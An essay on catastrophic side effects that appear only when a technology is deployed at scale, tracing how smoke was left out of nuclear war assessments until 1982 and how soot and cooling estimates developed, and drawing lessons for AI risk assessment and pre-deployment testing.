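# Catastrophic side effects discovered only after a technology is deployed at scale: nuclear winter and AI risk assessment

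## What it means for a harm to appear only at scale

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface, lasting for years, that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Nobody quantified the idea until 1982, 37 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. Until then, the known effects were blast, fire, radioactive fallout and possibly a loss of ozone. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed adding smoke to that list (Physics Today, *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*). Scientists still dispute the size of the effect. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, found them divided a few months after the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress. Weapons tests could not have revealed the problem because a bomb that goes off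 over a desert or an atoll burns no city. Even when Hiroshima burned in 1945, nobody noticed any cooling of the planet.

The nuclear winter case interests people who work on artificial intelligence because a developer can release the same AI model (a trained AI system) to millions of people at once. An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to judge what harm a model could do and how likely that harm is, usually so that a company or government can decide whether and how to release it. Much of the assessment relies on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing whether the model is dangerous before releasing it. Whether such tests could detect something like nuclear winter depends on what sort of harm it is.

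### Effects of scale and what they are not

An effect of scale is a consequence of a technology that is absent or undetectable when someone tests one unit, but appears when many units are in use. A unit can be a bomb, a car, a pill or a copy of a computer program. If a pill harms one patient in a million, the danger is present in every pill but undetectable in a trial of a few thousand people. A traffic jam, however, is absent from a single car, so a mechanic could not find it by taking the car apart.

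The traffic jam is also a system-level effect, a change in the behaviour of a whole system (a climate, a market, an institution) that nobody can attribute to any single unit. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complicated things from complex ones to explain why such effects are hard to foresee. A jet engine is complicated, but an engineer can work out what it will do from its parts and the predictable relations between them. In a complex system, the behaviour of the whole arises from interactions among the parts, so knowing each part well is not enough to predict what the whole will do. Research on bank failures uses a similar distinction. A much-cited definition from Kaufman and Scott, used in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), reserves "systemic risk" for the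 breakdown of an entire system as opposed to breakdowns in its components. Effects of scale include both system-level effects and simple sums of separate injuries, each of which an investigator could trace to a particular pill.

A single unit of a technology can cause an accident, while an effect of scale requires many units. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) treats accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, and discusses a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. That car would have been dangerous no matter how many Uber had built. An effect of scale may occur even when every unit works exactly as its designers intended.

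Misuse requires someone to use the technology unethically, for instance by forging a video of a politician. Nuclear winter is harder to separate from misuse, since nuclear war is deliberate destruction. But an attacker who burns a city to defeat an enemy would also cool their own farmland without intending to.

People can also know about a side effect beforehand and accept it. For example, the governments that built nuclear arsenals knew about fallout. A known harm may well grow with the number of units, but nobody needs a test to discover it.

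The remaining cases are defects that a better test of one unit would have found. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test of 1954. The scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other isotope contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. The consequences were terrible for the people downwind, but a single detonation was enough to expose the error.

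### Five ways a harm can depend on scale

A medicine can pass its trials and still injure many people once doctors prescribe it widely, because rare reactions add up. Aronson points out in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that an adverse reaction nobody sees among 1,000 patients may affect up to 0.3% of those who take the drug later.

Some responses have a threshold. A footbridge can be steady under a hundred walkers and swing from side to side under two hundred.

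Units can also affect one another. When one bank fails, depositors at other banks may panic and withdraw their money, causing those banks to fail too. Hacker and colleagues cite research on the bank runs of the 1930s, in which local failures set off cascades across the financial system. An auditor who looked only at one bank's books would not have found the cascade. Hacker and colleagues expect something comparable where many institutions deploy AI models trained on similar data.

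Sometimes a harm appears only at scale because the surroundings adapt to the technology. An antibiotic given to one patient clears up an infection. Millions of prescriptions also kill off the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to spread, so a drug that passed its test becomes, with no change in its chemistry, less effective.

Some harms accumulate slowly. The exhaust of one car disperses in minutes, but air pollution and lead from petrol became serious problems after very large numbers of cars had been running for a long time. Croy (1996) takes this example from the technology scholar David Collingridge in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.

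These overlap in practice. Nuclear winter, for example, requires both smoke adding up from many fires and a response from the atmosphere. Rare events differ from the other four because their harms stay separate. A billion uses produce more failures, but each is of a kind that a single use can produce. More tests of the same kind will therefore eventually find the problem, and the number needed can be calculated.

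### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a company tests a device 10,000 times and it never fails. Let p be the true chance of failure in one use, and assume that the uses are independent and that the tests resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

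(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases.

With n = 10,000 the limit is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. Over a billion uses that allows up to 300,000 failures.

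The figure of 300,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since the true rate may be far lower or even zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an analyst who uses the 95% limit in later calculations to be cautious can end up with bad decisions. It recommends drawing on other knowledge, such as the record of similar devices, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through those calculations.

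But a failure rate well below the ceiling can still matter, and tests can miss it. If a device fails once in a million uses, a run of 10,000 tests will show no failures about 99 times out of 100, but a billion uses will produce around 1,000 failures. To lower the ceiling to one expected failure in a billion uses, the company would need three billion clean tests, three times the number of uses.

### A response that is zero below a threshold

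Suppose a technology does no harm with up to 1,000 units in use, and each additional unit adds a fixed amount of harm. Tests of one, ten, or nine hundred units would all find zero harm. Extending a straight line through those results would predict zero harm from a million units, and repeating the single-unit test a billion times would only make the tester more confident in that wrong prediction.

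London's Millennium Bridge behaved much like this. It opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at a time, and lurched sideways so much that it closed two days later. The bridge's own engineers, writing in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, reported that walkers act as "negative dampers". Damping is the loss of energy that makes a swaying structure come to rest, and each walker cancels a little of it. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write the total as

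total damping = c₀ + N × σ

where c₀ is the damping of the empty bridge, N is the number of walkers and σ is the average contribution of one walker, which is usually negative. The total reaches zero at a critical number of walkers, N = −c₀/σ. Beyond it, small sways grow instead of dying out. In tests on the bridge the lurching set in at around 165 people, according to Science News' *Why the wiggle in a crowd's walk can put a wobble*. If we choose units so that the empty bridge has a damping of 165 and each walker removes 1, the sums are easy:

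| Walkers on the bridge | Damping left | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | dies away |
| 100 | 65 | dies away |
| 164 | 1 | dies away slowly |
| 166 | −1 | grows |

A single walker lowers a bridge's damping by about 0.6%, which is enough in principle to predict the critical number of walkers. Watching for swaying reveals nothing with one walker and not much with a hundred. Testing one unit therefore fails here partly because of what the tester chooses to measure, and choosing well requires some idea of the mechanism. The designers had no idea of it they could use, because existing descriptions of the phenomenon did not give the size of the force. The London bridge was also not the first to sway this way. A crowd of demonstrators had set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and Belykh and colleagues count about 30 such bridges in all, but the engineers wrote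 in Ingenia that the earlier cases had not become known to bridge builders.

The mechanism, which affects how easily such effects arise, is disputed. The engineers thought that walkers fell into step with the moving deck, so that their sideways pushes reinforced one another. Belykh and colleagues argue that people walking without coordination can start the motion, and that some of them may fall into step only afterwards. They simulated three mathematical models of walking, including one in which the walkers cannot synchronise, and in all three the large sways began at about the number of walkers at which total damping reached zero. This fits a video analysis of the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, which found at most 20% of the crowd in step. If they are right, a crowd can cross a threshold without anyone responding to anyone else's steps.

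### Three neighbouring ideas

Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* argues that early in the life of a technology, when people can still change it, they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. Nobody could foresee the smog in 1908, when the car's design was easy to alter, and cities, jobs and industries now depend on it. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this still requires prediction. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, and so could not have decided how much correctability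 was worth paying for.

The dilemma covers any harmful consequence discovered late, including one that a careful test of a single unit would have revealed. Harms that appear only at scale are one reason early knowledge is so hard to get, because there may be nothing to observe at that stage. Such harms may still be foreseeable. Crutzen and Birks estimated the effect of smoke from a large nuclear war before one had occurred.

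Bostrom's "Type-0" vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that makes the inadvertent devastation of civilization the default result of its discovery. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. By "inadvertent" he means that the harm comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. Even if the key actors had cooperated perfectly, they would have gone ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. According to existing analyses, the chance of this is negligible.

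A Type-0 disaster can therefore happen the first time anyone uses the technology. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the US bomb project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this, but if they had been wrong, one bomb would have been enough to cause the disaster. An effect of scale needs many units, and it can be as mild as a swaying footbridge. Nuclear winter resembles a Type-0 disaster in that it was hidden and could be devastating, but it fits the category badly because it takes a war to cause it, and inventing the bomb did not make that war the default outcome. Bostrom's "Type-2b" comes closer. In this type, many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined result is devastation, as it would be if global warming were several times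 worse than it is. Type-2b does not require anything to be hidden, though, since the actors may fully understand the damage and continue because each gains by it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed "structural" risk because they thought sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse left too much out. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, whether a person's action or a machine's failure. Taking a structural view means asking how a technology changes the situation in which people decide. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent but still debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped cause a war even though the trains ran as intended. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so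 steep than what set the snow moving.

Structural risk overlaps with effects of scale when the surrounding system adapts, and the railways are plausibly an example of both. But a structural risk always depends on people's incentives and choices, whereas smoke in the upper atmosphere blocks sunlight whatever anyone decides. A structural risk also doesn't require wide deployment, since one system in the hands of one government could be enough. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might let a state track an enemy's missile submarines, which would give the enemy a reason to strike early in a crisis.

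## How smoke was left out of nuclear war assessments until 1982

British bombers started fires in Hamburg in July 1943 that merged into a firestorm. A firestorm is a mass fire with one central rising column that draws in wind from all sides and can carry smoke very high. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm two years later. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) reproduces a photograph of the smoke taken that day from a US Army aircraft. Military planners and scientists therefore knew about burning cities and their smoke from the start of the nuclear age. By the 1950s some of them also suspected that a nuclear war could alter the climate, but they were thinking mostly of dust.

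### Fallout, dust and ozone

The wartime fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere ended with the first test in 1945. Fallout became a worry after Castle Bravo, a 1954 test whose yield had been badly miscalculated. About six hours after the explosion, ash began to fall on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 90 miles downwind, and on the people of Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles downwind. The boat was at least 40 miles outside the zone the Americans had closed. According to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, the ash was coral and soil that the fireball had sucked up and made radioactive, and it contaminated 7,000 square miles of the Pacific.

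A single bomb was enough to reveal the danger of fallout, which held researchers' attention for a long time. In 1967 the Defense Atomic Support Agency, part of the Pentagon, supported two conferences on the effects of a general war. The January conference dealt mainly with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the October one mainly with fallout and other releases of radioactive material.

A bomb that explodes near the ground also throws up dust. The finest dust can reach the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and reflect sunlight back into space. According to Spencer Weart's history *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022), the US Weather Bureau studied this in 1956 and thought a war could conceivably raise enough dust to start an ice age. The bureau did not publicise the study. Two years later the climatologist Helmut Landsberg wrote in an open review that the dust might alter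 the climate for a few years, but few people noticed.

Also in 1958, Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's special assistant for national security affairs, wrote the president a memo about a nuclear war exercise. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) quotes his judgement that the effect of such an exchange was "quite incalculable". Cutler added that nobody knew what it would do to the weather, crop cycles or human reproduction, even in countries that no bomb had hit. He thought it possible that life on the planet would end. So the White House knew how little anyone understood. But Cutler listed things that might be harmed, such as crops, without saying how, so a scientist could not have based a research programme on the memo.

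Scientists next studied damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Around 1970, chemists studying the exhaust of supersonic aircraft found that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. A nuclear fireball produces the same compounds by heating the air until its nitrogen and oxygen combine, and by 1973 several scientists were applying the new chemistry to nuclear war. A National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the question in 1975. According to Atomic Archive, the panel estimated that a war of 10,000 megatons could remove 30 to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere. But it expected the layer to recover.

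The panel did consider smoke, and concluded that a war could put as much dust and smoke into the air as a large volcanic eruption. Scientists believed that past eruptions had cooled the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two. The effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability", as quoted by the American Institute of Physics. The panel admitted that little was known about climate and that it could not exclude more dramatic effects.

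However, a volcano is a poor guide to burning cities. Its pale mineral particles scatter sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Soot is black and absorbs light, so the same mass of it blocks far more sunlight. Ten years after the panel met, Physics Today's *Nuclear winter a matter of degrees* still put the cooling from a large war's dust at only about one degree Celsius, and attributed the much higher newer estimates to soot.

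### Warnings without numbers

In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada drifted across the continent and, a few days later, lowered daytime highs in Washington, D.C., by an estimated several degrees Celsius. Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau described the event that December in the magazine *Weatherwise*. In 1956 the bureau warned about dust rather than smoke when it considered how a nuclear war might change the climate.

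A few people did consider smoke before 1982. In 1965, Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wrote a report on the environmental effects of nuclear weapons, and in 1966 E. S. Batten wrote one for the RAND Corporation on their effects on the atmosphere and climate. According to Physics Today, both studies "loosely mentioned" that smoke might severely affect the climate. The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich speculated about smoke as well as dust in 1970. In 1977, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues criticised the Academy panel for dismissing possible calamities, and warned that firestorms might pollute the atmosphere badly enough to drive humans to extinction.

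The idea was therefore in print at least 17 years before anyone quantified it. The oversight was a failure to follow up a published idea, which is narrower than it first appears and perhaps harder to excuse. But a reader in 1970 had no good way to tell the warning about smoke from other warnings about the end of the world. The public had scarcely noticed the scientists who tried to publicise the danger from dust in the 1960s, which the American Institute of Physics attributes to the number of apocalyptic predictions in circulation. An expert panel also could not have checked a claim that people might die out without an estimate of how much smoke there would be or how dark it would get.

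### How Crutzen and Birks came to calculate the smoke

Paul Crutzen was one of the chemists who had shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. By 1981 he was working at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany, and had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil to test a contentious claim that slash-and-burn clearing was a major source of carbon dioxide. He and John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado, wrote about the atmosphere for a special issue of the journal *Ambio* on the consequences of nuclear war. All the contributors worked from the same scenario, a war in June 1985 in which the two sides used 14,741 warheads totaling 5,742 megatons, nearly all of it in the northern hemisphere.

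Ozone was the obvious subject for Crutzen and Birks. But when Crutzen read the Academy's 1975 report, he worried that the panel had concentrated on dust and had not fully accounted for the smoke and smog from burning industrial centres and forests. Birks tells the story in "Supersonic airliners, ozone, and wildfire smoke", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in May 2026.

The mass of smoke can be estimated by multiplying the area that burns by the fuel on each square kilometre and the fraction of that fuel that turns into smoke. The loss of sunlight can then be calculated from this mass, the area over which winds would spread it, and the optical properties of smoke. Crutzen and Birks assumed that about a million square kilometres of forest would burn, and also considered fires in cities and in oil and gas fields. They concluded that the smoke would cut the sunlight reaching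 the ground at noon in summer by a factor of between 2 and 150.

The range is so wide partly because light falls off exponentially as it passes through smoke. If one layer lets through half the light, two layers let through a quarter and seven let through less than 1%. A factor of 150 is a little more than seven halvings, so about seven times as much smoke overhead turns a dull day into near darkness.

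The same arithmetic helps to explain why nobody noticed a change in the climate after Hiroshima. If, for illustration, the smoke of 1,000 burning cities, spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, would halve the sunlight, then the smoke of one city, spread the same way, would reduce it by about 0.07%. Nobody could have distinguished that drop from the effect of ordinary changes in cloud.

This required someone who thought of smoke as a quantity with a known yield per tonne of fuel, but not a climate simulation or physics that was advanced for the time. Crutzen had just been measuring smoke in Brazil, and measurements of soot had improved greatly since 1975. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had blotted out the sun and killed the dinosaurs. Weart suggests in his history that this may have made it easier for scientists to take a darkened Earth seriously.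 His suggestion is plausible but hard to test, and Crutzen's work on ozone and forest fires seems enough to explain the discovery.

In their *Ambio* paper, subtitled "Twilight at noon", Crutzen and Birks did not estimate any cooling or commit themselves on whether the smoke would make the surface colder or warmer. Smoke could do either, because it blocks sunlight but also heats the air around it and can trap some of the heat rising from the ground. Weart writes that Crutzen concluded a war could bring "a frozen twilight", but the paper described only the darkness. Richard Turco and colleagues published the first temperature estimates in 1983, and gave more weight to smoke from cities than from forests. Crutzen and Birks gave a good deal of attention to the nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that the fires would release into the lowest 10 or 12 kilometres of the atmosphere,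 where these gases could form smog.

### Why war planners counted blast and ignored fire

Two chemists writing for an environmental journal did this work, which is odd given that the US government had spent decades and a great deal of money studying the effects of its own weapons. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden tried to explain a closely related failure. For more than half a century, American planners calculated the damage from a nuclear strike by counting only the blast and leaving out fire, even though fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

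Her explanation rests on what she calls an organizational frame, an organization's settled view of which problems count and which it can solve. This view shapes what the organization measures. The US Air Force believed in precision bombing, the destruction of chosen targets such as a particular factory, and planning such an attack requires knowing what it takes to wreck a particular building. The Air Force therefore invested in understanding blast and recruited people who were good at it. Its blast predictions became very good, and planners routinely used them to draw up war plans. Knowledge about fire did not advance in the same way. Planners then regarded fire as unpredictable, which gave them a reason to keep leaving it out.

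*Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) gives an example of such a frame. Officers giving briefings on the nuclear war plan would show a rapid series of slides listing the percentage of each type of target that US forces expected to destroy. When somebody at one briefing asked how many people the plan would kill, the officer replied that the subject was counter-military operations and carried on.

The historian Thomas Hughes suggested to Eden that planners left out mass fire because they found it too horrible to think about or feared that it would repel the public. She looked for evidence of this and found none. The military showed no special sensitivity about fire, and nobody seemed worried that the details of the calculations would get out. She acknowledged that a study of the most senior officers, whom she had not focused on, might reveal more moral concern.

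The Pentagon came close to including fire damage in its war plans. In the 1980s a group led by the physicist Harold Brode, working on government contracts, developed a way to predict fire damage that fitted the existing methods for rating targets. In 1992 the Pentagon decided not to reconsider leaving fire out. Eden believes that this omission led planners to underestimate the damage each warhead would do, so they asked for more warheads, and more powerful ones, than their goals required. If she is right, neglecting fire helped enlarge the arsenals that would cause the fires and smoke in a nuclear war.

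Eden was studying damage to targets, so her explanation only partly applies to the climate. An organization with no figures for burned area would understandably not go on to estimate smoke. It is less clear why the Academy's panel, which had no targets to choose, treated smoke so lightly. Eden argues that expert communities outside the military reinforced the lopsided state of knowledge, and this may be part of the answer. Yet Ayres and Batten worked at institutes close to the defence world and did think of smoke, though they had no figure for it.

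### Was fire simply too hard to predict?

The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, thought that Eden had mistaken ordinary government work for a conspiracy. He argued that the fire danger was publicly known. In 1950 Hans Bethe published maps in *Scientific American* comparing the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton explosion. When Zimmerman first studied nuclear weapons in 1980, he learned that those above about 100 kilotons were useful mainly for starting fires. But nobody could reliably calculate a mass fire until the 1980s, so planners had no figures for fire damage to put into war plans. Bombs were also scarce and costly in the early decades, and planners had to use each one as effectively as possible. Zimmerman attributed the rest of the neglect of fire to secrecy, pressure and inertia.

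Zimmerman also had technical complaints. Eden opens her book with a 100-kiloton bomb exploding at ground level at the Pentagon, and finds that fire would destroy a larger area than blast. Zimmerman replied that a skilled planner would almost always explode the bomb in the air, because the shock wave reflected from the ground then strengthens the blast. The Hiroshima bomb went off at about 1,800 feet for this reason. According to Zimmerman, the official survey maps show that blast destroyed a far larger area of the city than fire did, and the map in Eden's book leaves out the blast damage.

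These are fair objections to her opening example. The charge of conspiracy is weaker, since Eden argues that organizations concentrate on what they do well, and "inertia" is close to what she describes. They disagree mainly about why planners left fire out. Zimmerman thinks it was because there were no methods for predicting fire, but Eden thinks those methods didn't exist because the organization had never needed them.

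Some evidence favours Zimmerman. Thomas Palmer, a critic who saw the *Ambio* paper as support for the antinuclear movement, noted in *Nuclear Winter Hysterics*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that researchers had been studying large fires in war and in the wild for many years. Eden herself describes a separate community of government officials and engineers who studied fire and concluded that nobody could predict a firestorm. They imagined fire spreading from one place to the next, with chance playing a part at each step, whereas Brode and the MIT physicist Theodore Postol looked at the whole burning region at once. If a bomb ignites thousands of buildings in the same minute, the order in which they burn may hardly matter, even though nobody can predict it.

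The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that Eden had treated Brode's predictions as correct even though other experts strongly contested them. Eden conceded much of this, saying that the dispute was still open, that she had used her best judgement, and that physical evidence might yet prove Brode wrong. Gusterson also wondered whether Brode's group had used a borrowed computer code outside the conditions it was made for, with adjustable factors to make it fit. Eden answered, after what she called preliminary research, that such factors matter less in studies of weapons effects than in weapons design. But weapons designers could check their codes against explosions, while nobody has been able to check a fire code against a modern city under nuclear attack. According to Robock and colleagues, how urban fuel would burn is still a key unknown.

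Zimmerman's argument is a reasonable defence of the war plans, at least until Brode's method arrived, but a poor defence of the environmental assessments. For a planner who must be sure of destroying a target, ignoring fire is cautious, because fire damage is uncertain and only adds to what the blast has already guaranteed. For someone assessing what a war would do to the rest of the world, ignoring fire means assuming there will be no smoke, which is the least cautious assumption available. That assessment also needs less precision. A prediction that sunlight would fall by a factor of between 2 and 150 was enough to show that the 1975 panel had missed something, though so wide a range would be useless for choosing targets.

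### Prompt effects in today's assessments

American defence assessments still leave out smoke. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a descendant of the agency that supported the 1967 conferences, estimates the consequences of nuclear explosions for the Pentagon. In 2024 the National Academies reviewed its methods in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*. In passages that Robock and colleagues quote, the reviewers found that the agency's work "focused on prompt effects and military objectives", which gave only "a partial accounting of the consequences". Prompt effects are the immediate ones. The agency's calculations covered blast and some fallout but not broader or longer-term effects. The reviewers wanted a better understanding of fires, damage in modern cities, electromagnetic pulses and changes in climate, and of the psychological, social and political consequences.

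By then 42 years had passed since the *Ambio* paper, and everyone at the agency must have known of the idea. Robock and colleagues, two of whom have spent years calculating the effects of nuclear winter, call this "willful ignorance". The finding doesn't establish a motive. It would fit Eden's account just as well, since an agency whose customers ask whether a target will be destroyed can keep answering that question for decades. Robock and colleagues want Congress to require the agency to calculate all the effects now missing from its analyses and to use the results in its planning. They also report that the main federal science agencies currently don't fund such research.

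## Nuclear winter estimates from 1983 to 2026

Crutzen and Birks calculated how dark a nuclear war might make a northern summer, but they did not calculate how cold it would get. Since 1983, researchers have estimated the cooling and the hunger that would follow, redoing the calculation with better computers and for different wars. They now largely agree on how smoke high in the air would lead to failed harvests, but their estimates of how much smoke the bombs would put there differ by a factor of 25 or more. This amount is called the soot injection, the mass of light-absorbing smoke (soot, or black carbon) that reaches the upper atmosphere. Researchers give it in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million tonnes.

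### From the fireball to the harvest

A one-megaton bomb gives off most of its heat in a pulse of about ten seconds. According to the National Academies, wood and plastics can ignite when they receive 10 to 15 times the heat of a sunny day, which can happen kilometres from the explosion. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. These later fires reportedly played a large role in Hiroshima.

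The multiplication that gives the mass of smoke also gives the soot, with a separate factor for how much of the fuel burns:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × fraction of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned

Several studies assume that a bomb of about the Hiroshima size burns 13 square kilometres, an area they take from Hiroshima, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. A war with 100 such bombs would then burn 1.3 billion square metres. If every square metre holds 160 kilograms of fuel, all of it burns, and each kilogram yields 20 grams of soot, the war would produce about 4.2 Tg of soot. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, it would produce 0.26 Tg. Both fuel figures appear in published studies of this war.

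The hot smoke rises until it is no lighter than the air around it. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most particles within about a week. The stratosphere above it, which begins about 7 kilometres up at the poles and 16 or more at the equator, is so dry that particles can stay there for years. Water vapour in the rising air releases heat as it condenses into cloud. This can lift the plume by several more kilometres and so affect which layer the smoke reaches, but the cloud may also rain out some of the soot. Fresh soot repels water, but over a day or two it picks up coatings that make it easier to wash out.

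Soot that stalls in the upper troposphere can still rise, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which carries it upward. Researchers call this self-lofting. Winds spread the soot around the northern hemisphere within months, and after two or three years it is distributed about equally between the two hemispheres.

The National Academies compared many climate simulations and found that, up to about 5 teragrams (Tg), each teragram of soot in the stratosphere reduces the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. The ground receives roughly 185 watts per square metre on average, so 5 Tg removes about 7%. Beyond that, each added teragram has less effect, because soot can't block light that other soot has already absorbed. On the Academies' fitted curve, 20 Tg removes about 51 watts per square metre and 40 Tg about 82.

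Land cools within weeks because only a shallow layer of soil stores heat, whereas the upper ocean takes about a decade to adjust. The surface then cools further because snow and sea ice spread and reflect more sunlight, and because colder air holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas. In the simulations, after an injection of several teragrams, temperatures are lowest two to four years after the war, and land cools two to four times as much as the sea. Rainfall also drops because less water evaporates from a colder surface.

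Crops then suffer from cold, dim light and drought. How many people starve depends on factors that climate models don't include, such as food stocks, trade and how much grain goes to animals.

### The superpower war

Turco's co-authors in 1983 were Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, and the five became known as TTAPS, from their initials. In their baseline war, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons. Fires burned 12,000 square kilometres of city centres, 230,000 of other urban and suburban land and 500,000 of countryside. The fires produced about 225 Tg of smoke, including about 70 Tg of soot. A month later the land was at about −20°C, and it stayed colder than normal for 300 days.

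TTAPS calculated this for a single column of air above a surface that stored no heat. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains that the column represented the middle of a continent. Critics objected that the model had no ocean to give off warmth and treated rain only crudely. But TTAPS had also left out effects that prolong the cold. In 1984 Robock found that the spread of snow and sea ice made the cold last longer, and in 1985 Malone and colleagues found that self-lofting would keep the soot in the atmosphere longer.

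Also in 1983, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, in the Soviet Union, were the first to simulate nuclear winter with a three-dimensional climate model. Their model was extremely coarse, with two layers of air and grid boxes of 12 by 15 degrees, above a shallow ocean. With 150 Tg of smoke, simulated land temperatures still fell far below freezing.

Other three-dimensional studies found less cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research reviewed the newer results in "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. They expected a milder and shorter cooling than TTAPS had, more like autumn than winter. TTAPS published their own reappraisal in *Science* in 1990. They now expected summer temperatures on land in the northern mid-latitudes to fall by an average of 10 to 20°C, and maintained that a nuclear winter was a likely result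 of a large war. The two reappraisals are closer than their wording suggests, because a drop of 10°C in July would bring autumn weather to much of Europe and could ruin the harvest.

Few new studies appeared after the Cold War. Robock and colleagues returned to the question in 2007, using a NASA climate model that included the full ocean and 23 layers of atmosphere up to 80 kilometres. They simulated ten years, where earlier simulations had covered weeks or months. After they added 150 Tg of soot to the upper troposphere, the simulated global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C below normal after a decade. For comparison, the world was around 6°C colder than today at the coldest point of the last ice age.

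The simulated cold lasted much longer in 2007 than in 1983 because sunlight lifted the soot far above the rain. TTAPS had put most of the soot within a few kilometres of the ground, where rain would soon remove it. Only about 3.5 Tg of the 46 Tg of soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere. In 2019 Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case with a more detailed climate model, which had 66 layers and allowed soot particles to grow. The soot fell out sooner than in 2007, but the first few years were even colder, with frost in summer over much of the northern hemisphere.

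These two studies came from overlapping groups, and both assumed 150 Tg of soot. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of how the climate would respond to that much soot, but it doesn't indicate how much soot a war would produce.

### A hundred small bombs

In *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output*, Harrison (2026) dates a second wave of research from 2007, when researchers turned to regional war. In the standard scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's cities. Toon, by then at the University of Colorado, led the work estimating that this would produce about 5 Tg of soot. Robock's group at Rutgers University found that this much soot would cool the globe by more than 1°C on average.

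In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues used a climate model that simulated atmospheric chemistry, the ocean and sea ice. The simulated world cooled by 1.1°C in the first year and by a maximum of 1.6°C about five years later. In 2019, Toon and colleagues modeled a larger war, with 250 weapons of up to 100 kilotons. They estimated that it would produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot and cool the world by 2 to 5°C.

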